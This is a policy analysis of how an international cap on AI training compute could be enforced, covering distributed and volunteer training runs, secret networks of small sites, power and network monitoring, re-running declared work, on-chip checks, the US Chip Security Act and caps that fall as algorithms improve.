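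The argument about fibre is weaker than it used to be. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get without new cables. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional data parallelism. In a separate test with real models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. A much larger model would need more bandwidth, but an authority can't rely on cable construction to detect a training run spread over many sites.

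The bigger difficulty with known companies is adding up the computation across sites. Suppose a company splits a run of 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP equally over four sites. Each site's log shows 3×10²⁶ FLOP, well below a cap of 10²⁷. An auditor would recognise the four jobs as one run only if the logs identified the weights each job worked on and the other sites it exchanged updates with. A cluster cap also needs a provision for linked sites, like the one in the American export rule of November 2026.

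### Volunteers training in the open

Several groups have trained models over the internet with chips from many contributors. The compute figures here use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10²² FLOP | Approved participants, with up to 112 H100s |
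| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10²³ FLOP | Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10²² FLOP | Anyone; 330 machines took part, mostly with consumer graphics chips |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model performs about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on several other tests. Meta's model was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, puts the number of participants at about 20 and calls the model a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

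Epoch AI's review found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs were about a thousand times smaller than the largest centralised ones. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that these projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

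The runs of 2026 support the doubts about growth. Covenant-72B came more than a year after INTELLECT-1 but used only about eight times as much compute. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor to its decentralised models, centrally.

A fixed cap doesn't move with the frontier, so a decentralised network can break it while lagging far behind the leading companies. Training Covenant-72B took almost half of 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI compares decentralised training with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins. At its peak speed, that network could have performed about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is twenty times a cap of 10²⁴ but only a fiftieth of a cap of 10²⁷. A network with $30 billion of infrastructure, as much as Bitcoin has, could reach 3×10²⁷ FLOP.

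Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's speed doesn't translate directly to AI, so Pluralis-8B may be a better guide. At Pluralis-8B's rate of work per machine, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 40 days would take about 13,000 machines, and reaching 10²⁷ would take 13 million. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. A popular volunteer project could therefore plausibly exceed the low cap, but home computers seem unlikely to exceed the high one for now.

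An authority could find a training project spread over many sites without satellites, because the organisers advertise for participants and publish their progress. Stopping it may be harder. Kryś and colleagues describe a possible "no off-switch" problem, in which the participants' machines coordinate directly and the run continues when some of them leave. In 2025 they found that no training system was yet fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for that.

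The 2026 runs still had people an authority could contact. Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, operated the services that admitted new machines and saved copies of the model. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through an online storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare, and a validator program selected which updates were used. A court order to either developer would probably have badly damaged its run. The MIRI draft treaty would also have required Covenant-72B's participants to register their servers, since eight B200s are slightly faster than 16 H100s. The registration requirement would not have covered most of the home computers that trained Pluralis-8B.

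Enforcing a cap against these projects would have drawbacks. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised training could let people contribute private data without handing it to a company, and could reduce the power of the largest developers. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop volunteers from training models that are years behind the frontier.

### The 16-chip rule

A secret network of small sites has neither the visible buildings of a large company nor the publicity of a volunteer project. The MIRI draft already counts small clusters that work on the same job as one cluster, so an unregistered network of them would break the 16-chip rule from the start. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies enforcement as the gap. If inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network.

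The drafters had expected slow connections to make training across many sites impractical. They set the draft's limit at 25 gigabits per second because that is slower than the links in AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Low-communication training methods have made slow connections less of an obstacle.

A MIRI researcher simulated distributed training, using results from published experiments to predict how it would perform at scales nobody has tried. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concludes that hardware that doesn't trigger monitoring could be used to exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. Passing 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than $4 billion of hardware, a cost that MIRI calls "unappealing, but not prohibitive". Even two or three times that cost would not be prohibitive for a major government.

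MIRI responded by adding a limit on memory. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, would have to be registered, whatever its speed. Memory matters because a site has to store its part of the model and the intermediate results of training, and some chips have more memory for their speed than others. MIRI estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

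The increase in sites probably helps enforcement more than the increase in cost, which a determined state could pay. If each site independently had a 0.1% chance of being exposed in a year, going from 1,000 sites to 5,000 would raise the chance of at least one exposure from 63% to over 99%. However, a government hiding its own network could lower the risk at every site at once, because it controls the police and can pressure power companies.

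*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends combining limits on clusters with chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting (searching financial records for hidden spending). MIRI expects a frontier-scale network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one to install and maintain it. It argues that nobody could be sure of keeping all those technicians quiet.

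Finding one site might also lead inspectors to the rest, since the sites have to exchange data. Kryś and colleagues are less confident, because INTELLECT-1's machines synchronised only about every 38 minutes and they think an operator could probably disguise such traffic. Without a tip, the draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year would achieve little against thousands of ordinary-looking buildings.

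The tools discussed so far therefore vary a lot in what they can contribute:

| Tool | One company's large sites | Open volunteer project | Secret network of small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Find the sites | Add little to what organisers publish | Miss most or all of the sites |
| Chip registry and sales records | Show the owner and number of chips | Cover large servers but not home computers | May show that chips are missing, but not where they are |
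| Developers' and cloud providers' reports | Show the run if someone combines the sites' logs | Identify organisers and rented chips | Show only rented chips, if there are any |
| Inspections and interviews | Check known sites and staff | Reach the organisers and large contributors | Need a lead to the first site |

MIRI's argument about technicians is strongest for frontier-scale training. Its proposed treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run slightly above that cap needs far fewer chips, sites and people. The memory limit also makes such a run harder, but a violator may still be able to carry it out with a small group that keeps the secret.

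### Would a cap mean controlling all computing?

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) objects to governing AI as a separate technology. He argues that what people call AI is a set of uses of ordinary computing, and depends on chips, networks, data and software that also serve many other purposes. In a later version of the paper, *It's just distributed computing*, he describes this as a "globally ubiquitous system of distributed computing". In his view, controlling AI would mean regulating chip production, the internet, cloud companies, data and software together. He thinks many current proposals would either be unworkable or concentrate power to an extraordinary and dangerous degree.

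Distributed training makes Mueller's argument, which isn't specifically about compute caps, more relevant to them. If chips in different cities can train one model over ordinary connections, an authority can't tell what a small cluster is doing without knowing which other machines it works with. Finding this out for every small cluster could require surveillance of a lot of innocent internet traffic.

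One reply is that large training runs still need many specialised chips. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change where developers can use their chips but don't reduce the computation they need, so export controls and other limits on chips remain relevant. An authority can track AI chips without supervising every laptop and website. Somebody has to buy and install the chips for thousands of secret sites, and each purchase and technician gives investigators another chance to discover the network.

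This is a good answer for caps of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, because a run that large needs many more chips than a violator could buy unnoticed. It is much weaker at 10²⁴, where a network could be small or use gaming graphics chips. To rule out every such run, an authority would have to register consumer hardware or monitor home internet connections, which is close to what Mueller fears. A less intrusive regime would prosecute the organisers of open projects, track the more powerful chips, and accept that it will miss some small secret runs.

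## Technical checks on what known chips are doing

Chips that run a model for users can also train one, so an authority that has located every chip in a declared data centre still doesn't know whether the owner is keeping to the cap. The owner of a large site could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day and spend the rest of the quarter serving customers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest handling this through "compute accounting". The data centre logs what its chips do, a verifier confirms as many entries as possible, and the operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of that size would take only 1.3% of what 10,000 H100s can do in 90 days, so the verifier would have to confirm nearly all of the chip-hours. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a site with a million H100s could leave up to 13% unconfirmed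 over the same period.

The available checks differ in how much the verifier must trust the chips, which belong to the party under suspicion. A power meter requires no trust in the chips, but a report from a chip's own firmware requires a lot.

### Power meters

A meter on the power cable works independently of any hardware or software that the owner controls. If the owner gave them access, inspectors could add meters to existing data centres and secure the meters against tampering. Every operation uses some energy, so the electricity a chip consumes puts an upper limit on how much it can have computed. The limit is loose because different operations use different amounts of energy.

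Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how loose it is. They start from a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter records only the total energy used for arithmetic and overhead, which covers everything else, such as the power an idle chip draws. In tests on the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. The estimated overhead was 60 to 101 watts. A verifier who knows how much work the owner declared can therefore calculate only a range of plausible energy use, and undeclared work can fit inside that range.

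They call the ambiguity β. It is the largest amount of hidden computation that the power reading can't exclude, divided by the most the machine could compute in the same period in the declared number format. If β were 0.5, the hidden work could equal half of the machine's capacity. Two limits determine β, and the smaller one applies:

- the energy that the declared work leaves unexplained, divided by the least energy a hidden operation could take
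- the capacity that the declared work leaves free

For a verifier who knew only the power use and the number format of the declared work, β was 1.16 in the worst case. β can exceed 1 because an A100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit ones. The chip's full 8-bit capacity is 2 on the same scale, so the meter rules out less than half of what the chip could physically do.

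The real ambiguity may be smaller, because this calculation sets every unknown to its worst value for the verifier, and perhaps no actual workload combines them all. But the researchers ran test workloads in which hidden computation equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity passed the check. The worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information narrows the range. Each row of this table adds a condition to the ones above it:

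| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Largest H100 site where a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days could be ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and declared number format | 1.16 | 110 chips |
| Re-running the declared work shows its energy cost | 0.34 | 380 chips |
| Hidden work resembles the language-model layers in the tests | 0.071 | 1,800 chips |
| The chip has the overhead of a working chip, not a cold one | 0.059 | 2,200 chips |

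The last column is only an illustration. It assumes that the A100 results apply to H100s and that the ambiguity grows in proportion to the number of chips, neither of which the study claims. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days takes about 130 H100s anyway, so a meter on its own adds nothing under a cap at that level. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the site sizes would be a thousand times larger, and the full set of conditions would cover any single data centre that exists today.

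Re-running the declared work lowers β the most in absolute terms. The verifier repeats the work on its own chips and measures the energy used, instead of allowing for the full range. This assumes the two sets of hardware behave almost identically. Three more A100s gave results within 2% to 3% of each other, but the researchers didn't test different models of chip. If the mismatch were as large as they suggest for chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

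A harder condition is that the verifier must know the clock speed at the monitored site, which is the number of cycles a chip completes per second. Clock speed and voltage change together, and the researchers estimate that this can alter the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running leaves β at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock speed. An antenna beside the rack might pick it up from the chip's radio emissions, but they left that for future work. So the lower three rows describe what a verifier might achieve with better instruments than those available today.

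The worst-case assumption about hidden work looks too pessimistic. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments, about 0.5 picojoules each, multiplied zeros and so accomplished nothing. Layers from Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, used at least 2.5 picojoules per operation, but two tested configurations don't establish a minimum for all useful computation. For a cap on training, it seems more natural to assume that anyone secretly training a frontier model would use 16-bit arithmetic. This assumption lowers β to 0.66 for a meter alone and 0.23 with re-running, again only if the verifier knows the clock speed.

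A real installation would probably do worse than the experiments in some ways. Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and read the energy from the chip's own counter. A meter on the cable would also record power conversion losses and electricity used for cooling, which add uncertainty. On the other hand, they used only the total energy, and the way power rises and falls over time may help distinguish training from other work.

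### Network monitors and bandwidth limits

Training and serving produce different network traffic. Chips that train a model together keep exchanging large updates, while chips that serve users mostly send out text. A monitor on the cables can measure how much data passes and when, without reading it.

Software can combine such measurements to guess what a cluster is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used power consumption, network traffic and measurements from the chips to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result comes from cooperative data centres, and according to Kimpson and colleagues, later work found that existing classifiers lose accuracy when an operator disguises the workload.

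Even without deception, 5% is a high error rate. If a site ran 10,000 permitted jobs in a month and the classifier got 5% of them wrong, inspectors would have 500 false alarms to investigate. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detection from power consumption alone. Scher and Thiergart think classification could become feasible if inspectors got temporary access to the operator's code, since they could then record what known jobs look like at that site.

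Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the updates that separate groups would have to exchange to train one model together. The verifier needs physical access and continued monitoring, but no access to code. They expect that operators could set this up with minor changes to existing equipment.

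The limit can be very tight, because text needs little bandwidth. Suppose 128 chips together write 200,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, or 0.8 megabytes a second. The 16-bit weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, so sending them once at that rate would take almost three days, far longer than INTELLECT-1's machines went between exchanges. Compressing the updates would shorten the wait, so the authority would have to lower the limit as low-communication training methods improved. The operator would also need either those three days or a supervised transfer to install a new model.

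A bandwidth limit doesn't restrict training inside the group, so its usefulness depends on the cap. The 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about three months, but they would need 250 years to reach 10²⁷. To enforce a 10²⁴ cap, the authority would have to use much smaller groups, which might not have enough memory to serve the largest models.

Reinforcement learning is hard to catch with either classifiers or bandwidth limits, because generating attempts at problems looks much like serving users, and both send out only text. A group of chips behind a slow connection could therefore contribute a lot to a training run if it received new weights from time to time. The authority would have to monitor incoming data at least as strictly as outgoing data.

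### Re-running declared work

A verifier can learn much more by repeating some of the computation. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed in 2023 a scheme for checking large training runs this way:

1. During training, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the weights did.
2. The developer keeps the training data, the code, and snapshots of the model from regular points in the run.
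3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer shows where in a declared run each one came from.
4. The verifier starts from one snapshot, repeats the next segment of training and checks that the result agrees with the developer's record.

A fingerprint that fits no declared run is evidence of undeclared training. A large run occupies many chips for a long time, so even a small sample of chips is likely to include some of them. The verifier has to trust the chip's firmware to record the fingerprints, but can do the recomputation on its own hardware.

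Sampling reduces the computation a verifier has to repeat. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s divides its 90-day log into 10,000 equal segments, and 1.3% of them are false, enough to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the verifier re-runs 230 segments chosen at random, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. This takes as much computation as 230 H100s can do in 90 days. For the million-chip site with a cap of 10²⁷, where 13% of the log would have to be false, 22 segments would give the same chance.

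Recomputing a segment rarely reproduces the weights exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore has to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

Shavit's scheme mainly covered training runs. Scher and Thiergart extend re-running to a site's other declared workloads, so that the verifier can subtract all the work it has confirmed from the available chip-hours. They also address secrecy, probably the biggest practical obstacle, because a developer would have to hand over code, data and weights that rivals would want. They propose doing the recomputation in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak anything, but call this "a tall order". If the site serves customers, the verifier would also need some of their requests, which raises privacy problems.

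Cryptography might reduce how much a developer has to reveal, but Kimpson and colleagues list weaknesses in the existing methods. Proofs that a particular training run took place depend on the operator's cooperation. Some proofs are meant to show that an operator ran a model for users, but the operator can pass them with little compute by running a "hollow" model instead of the real one. Other methods show that the operator did at least the work it declared, which is useful for accounting but doesn't put an upper limit on the total.

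Re-running has a related gap, because a successful check confirms that the declared work is real but not that the chips did nothing else. The verifier also has to compare the time the work needs with the time in the log. If a job that supposedly occupied 1,000 chips for a week takes only four days on identical hardware, the operator has to explain the other 72,000 chip-hours. Power readings are more useful here, since they can help show whether the chips were idle.

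### Checks built into the chip

The remaining tools rely on the chip or something attached to it. They need less labour than inspections and can run continuously, but the owner physically holds the hardware and may have years to study it.

| Tool | Who must cooperate | Can existing chips use it? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Chip owner, chip designer, operator of the reference servers | Yes, if they can prove their identity electronically | Demonstrated on H100s |
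| Expiring licences | Chip designer, licensing authority, chip owner | A weak version could come as a firmware update; stronger ones need new chips | Proposal |
| Workload reports | Chip designer and owner | H100s already have the counters | Counters exist, but not a tamper-resistant way to read them |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Chip designer, installer, chip owner | Possibly, with an added processor | In need of research and development |

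The most advanced checks verify a chip's location. A trusted reference server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, it came from at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. An owner can slow a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the key is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested.

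Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. Avellar and Grunewald think it could be in use within about a year. They rate it as highly effective and not invasive, because it uses identity features that chips already have. It doesn't help much while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, since they have to be switched on and connected to reply.

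CSET is more cautious. Its researchers expect the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial" and the main benefit to be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. They say the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. CSET therefore recommends physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. It also wants an independent, BIS-certified organisation to run the servers, and a trial period for companies to test different methods.

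An expiring licence goes further by requiring regular permission for the chip to keep operating. In one design Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new signed licence to continue. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100. Because they are spread across the chip, no single failure disables the system, but none of them has a tamper-proof enclosure.

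An allowance does not by itself cap training compute, because it limits the operations of one chip rather than the total for one model. An H100 performs about 3×10²² FLOP in a year of useful work, so 32 chips with a year's allowance each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce a cap, the licence would also have to control which chips may work together, or the authority would have to issue allowances so small that the chips could hardly serve users either.

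A chip could instead report what it has done. According to Ansari, H100s already count their operations, instructions, memory accesses and data transfers. A regulator could adapt these counters for less than new hardware would cost. But engineers designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers this approach the weakest against a determined opponent. He suggests using it first for domestic regulation, where companies have more reason to cooperate. Such reports need tamper-resistant connections and trusted monitoring firmware. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that neither existed yet.

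Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are the most ambitious proposal. They would put a secure second processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Data and instructions going to and from the chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory or block connections to other chips. One device could therefore both supply the fingerprints for Shavit's scheme and enforce a bandwidth limit. Ansari points out that a single processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks but leaves a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip.

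Estimates from 2024 were fairly optimistic about how long this would take. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If those firms began in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

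Two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, the progress that outsiders can see is mostly in location checks, which are the least relevant to a cap. In April 2026 Ansari still placed on-chip metering among ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. The estimates may have been reasonable if development had started immediately, but they are little help in predicting when a device will be available if nobody has committed to building it.

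Protecting chips from tampering by a government is also much harder than protecting them from a smuggler, because a government can take them apart in a laboratory. Ansari argues that treaties should adopt the standard nuclear inspectors use, that tampering should leave evidence, rather than require chips that are impossible to tamper with. This makes the engineering easier, but someone has to visit the chips to look for the evidence, so the tools would reduce the need for inspectors rather than replace them.

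### The Chip Security Act

Since 2025, American legislators have tried to require location checks to stop chips from being smuggled to China. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, initially wanted two sets of rules, one to require tracking and one to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster said the tracking technology was readily available, and independent experts agreed. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced in May 2025, would require companies to build location verification into AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

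Later drafting made the requirement more flexible. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must allow verification of whether a chip has been diverted, as far as is practicable with the techniques available when the law takes effect. It can be hardware, firmware, software or periodic audits at the buyer's site, so a company might satisfy the law without any electronic check. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, which would give an owner time to prepare.

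The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that same month, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia was more positive in private. According to Newsroom America's account of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), company representatives working with him on technical questions reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

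Foster's account is plausible, given the demonstrations on H100s. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a related Nvidia product, Fleet Intelligence, which was announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. But the association and Foster may both be right, because a tool can work for willing customers without having been tested against smugglers.

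Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds, saying it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a web page from supporters of the bill, says the text explicitly forbids such features. The clause it cites says only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring them, which is weaker than a ban. Either way, the bill has moved away from Foster's original idea of chips that won't start without a licence, which was the part closest to enforcing a cap.

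The bill's supporters now hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Senate was set to include it along with two other export-control bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 5 December, Congress had still not passed the defence bill. McGuire expected three export-control measures to pass by the end of the year, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

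McGuire also describes a hearing at which senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting them to China. Huang didn't give a number. Location checks could help answer such questions in future, at least for chips that are switched on.

They would be much less useful for a cap. The Act covers only chips that leave the United States, so it wouldn't apply to most of the leading American developers' data centres. It also has a different purpose. The version Huizenga offered to the House in 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, opens with the statement that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI. China's embassy has condemned the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill, and Beijing might be reluctant to accept a system with that history in a treaty.

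A chip's location doesn't reveal its use. Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, user and purpose as separate questions that need separate checks. The reported arrangement in Johor, in which Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, would have passed a location check because the chips were in Malaysia, whether they were used to answer customers' questions or to train Alibaba's next model.

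## Caps that fall as algorithms improve

The checks described so far measure how much compute a developer uses, but the purpose of a cap is to limit what models can do. The same compute produces a more capable model each year, so a fixed cap allows steadily more capable models even if everyone obeys it. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training a model takes 10,000 H100s in 2022. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, about 1,000 H100s can train an equally capable model in 2024. The authority can lower the cap to compensate, but each reduction makes the cap harder to enforce.

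### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Researchers measure a gain by the compute it saves. If new methods reach an old result with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches a run of 3×10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods. Efficiency gains include those from better training data as well as better algorithms.

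Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate how fast efficiency rises. Both start from a list of models with their training compute, release dates and capability scores. In the first, researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. In the second, they use the whole list to fit an equation that relates compute, capability and time.

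Fitting a trend line to a few models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that saving were repeated every month, it would be more than 200-million-fold a year. The equations depend on doubtful assumptions. One equation relies on the assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that this could make its estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

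The standard historical estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. Most later estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and found a 16-fold or 60-fold annual fall, depending on how it averaged results across capability levels. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a common scale. According to Epoch AI, its three methods gave annual falls of sixfold, tenfold and twentyfold.

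| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95% intervals for different model families) |
| MIRI, overall expectation | Mostly pre-training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

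The low estimates agree less than they seem to, because they don't all measure progress in training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures of about three- or fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One of the three comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured how much cheaper it has become to run models.

How fast a cap must fall depends on its purpose. MIRI's figure describes catch-up, in which a later model matches an earlier one with less compute. Distillation helps a lot with this. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't let developers surpass the best existing models in the same way. A cap meant to keep new models below today's frontier would therefore have to fall at the catch-up rate, while one meant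 only to prevent models far beyond the frontier could perhaps fall more slowly.

### Whether a cap would slow the progress that erodes it

Some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to much larger runs, the study estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Methods whose benefit grows with scale accounted for a factor of 1,309, and everything else accounted for a factor of about 2.6.

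Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the apparent gains in algorithmic efficiency would have been much smaller if training runs had not kept growing. If so, a cap that stops runs from growing would also slow the rise in efficiency, and the authority could lower the cap more gradually.

This argument is hopeful but a weak basis for a treaty. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. The experiments also left out post-training, and the figure for improvements in data came from earlier research. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A new method could still produce a large one-off gain at whatever size the cap allowed.

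### AI systems are speeding up the research

All these estimates cover a period when people did most of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this period is ending. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. It reviewed internal performance data, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

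METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

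Efficiency must have accelerated more than overall progress did, because it is only one of two inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if capabilities improve twice as fast without faster growth in training compute, efficiency has to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because these rates compound, efficiency that previously rose threefold a year would now rise between 16-fold (3^2.5) and 27-fold (3³) a year.

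That calculation applies only to Anthropic, which doesn't publish its best methods, so other developers may not be able to use them yet. But a cap has to restrain companies like Anthropic. If an authority estimated efficiency from published models, it would set the cap too high for the developers with the best secret methods.

### How soon a falling cap outruns detection

To hold capability constant, an authority has to divide the cap by the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has grown. If efficiency triples every year, the cap has to fall by a factor of 243 in five years. The table shows when the highest proposed caps, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would reach 7.7×10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly the lowest cap that remote detection can support, because the largest site it might miss could perform that much computation in 90 days.

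| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after five years | Time to reach 7.7×10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP | 3.5 years | 9.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4.1×10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10²² FLOP | 1.1 years | 3 years |
| 20-fold | 3.1×10²⁰ FLOP | 10 months | 2.3 years |

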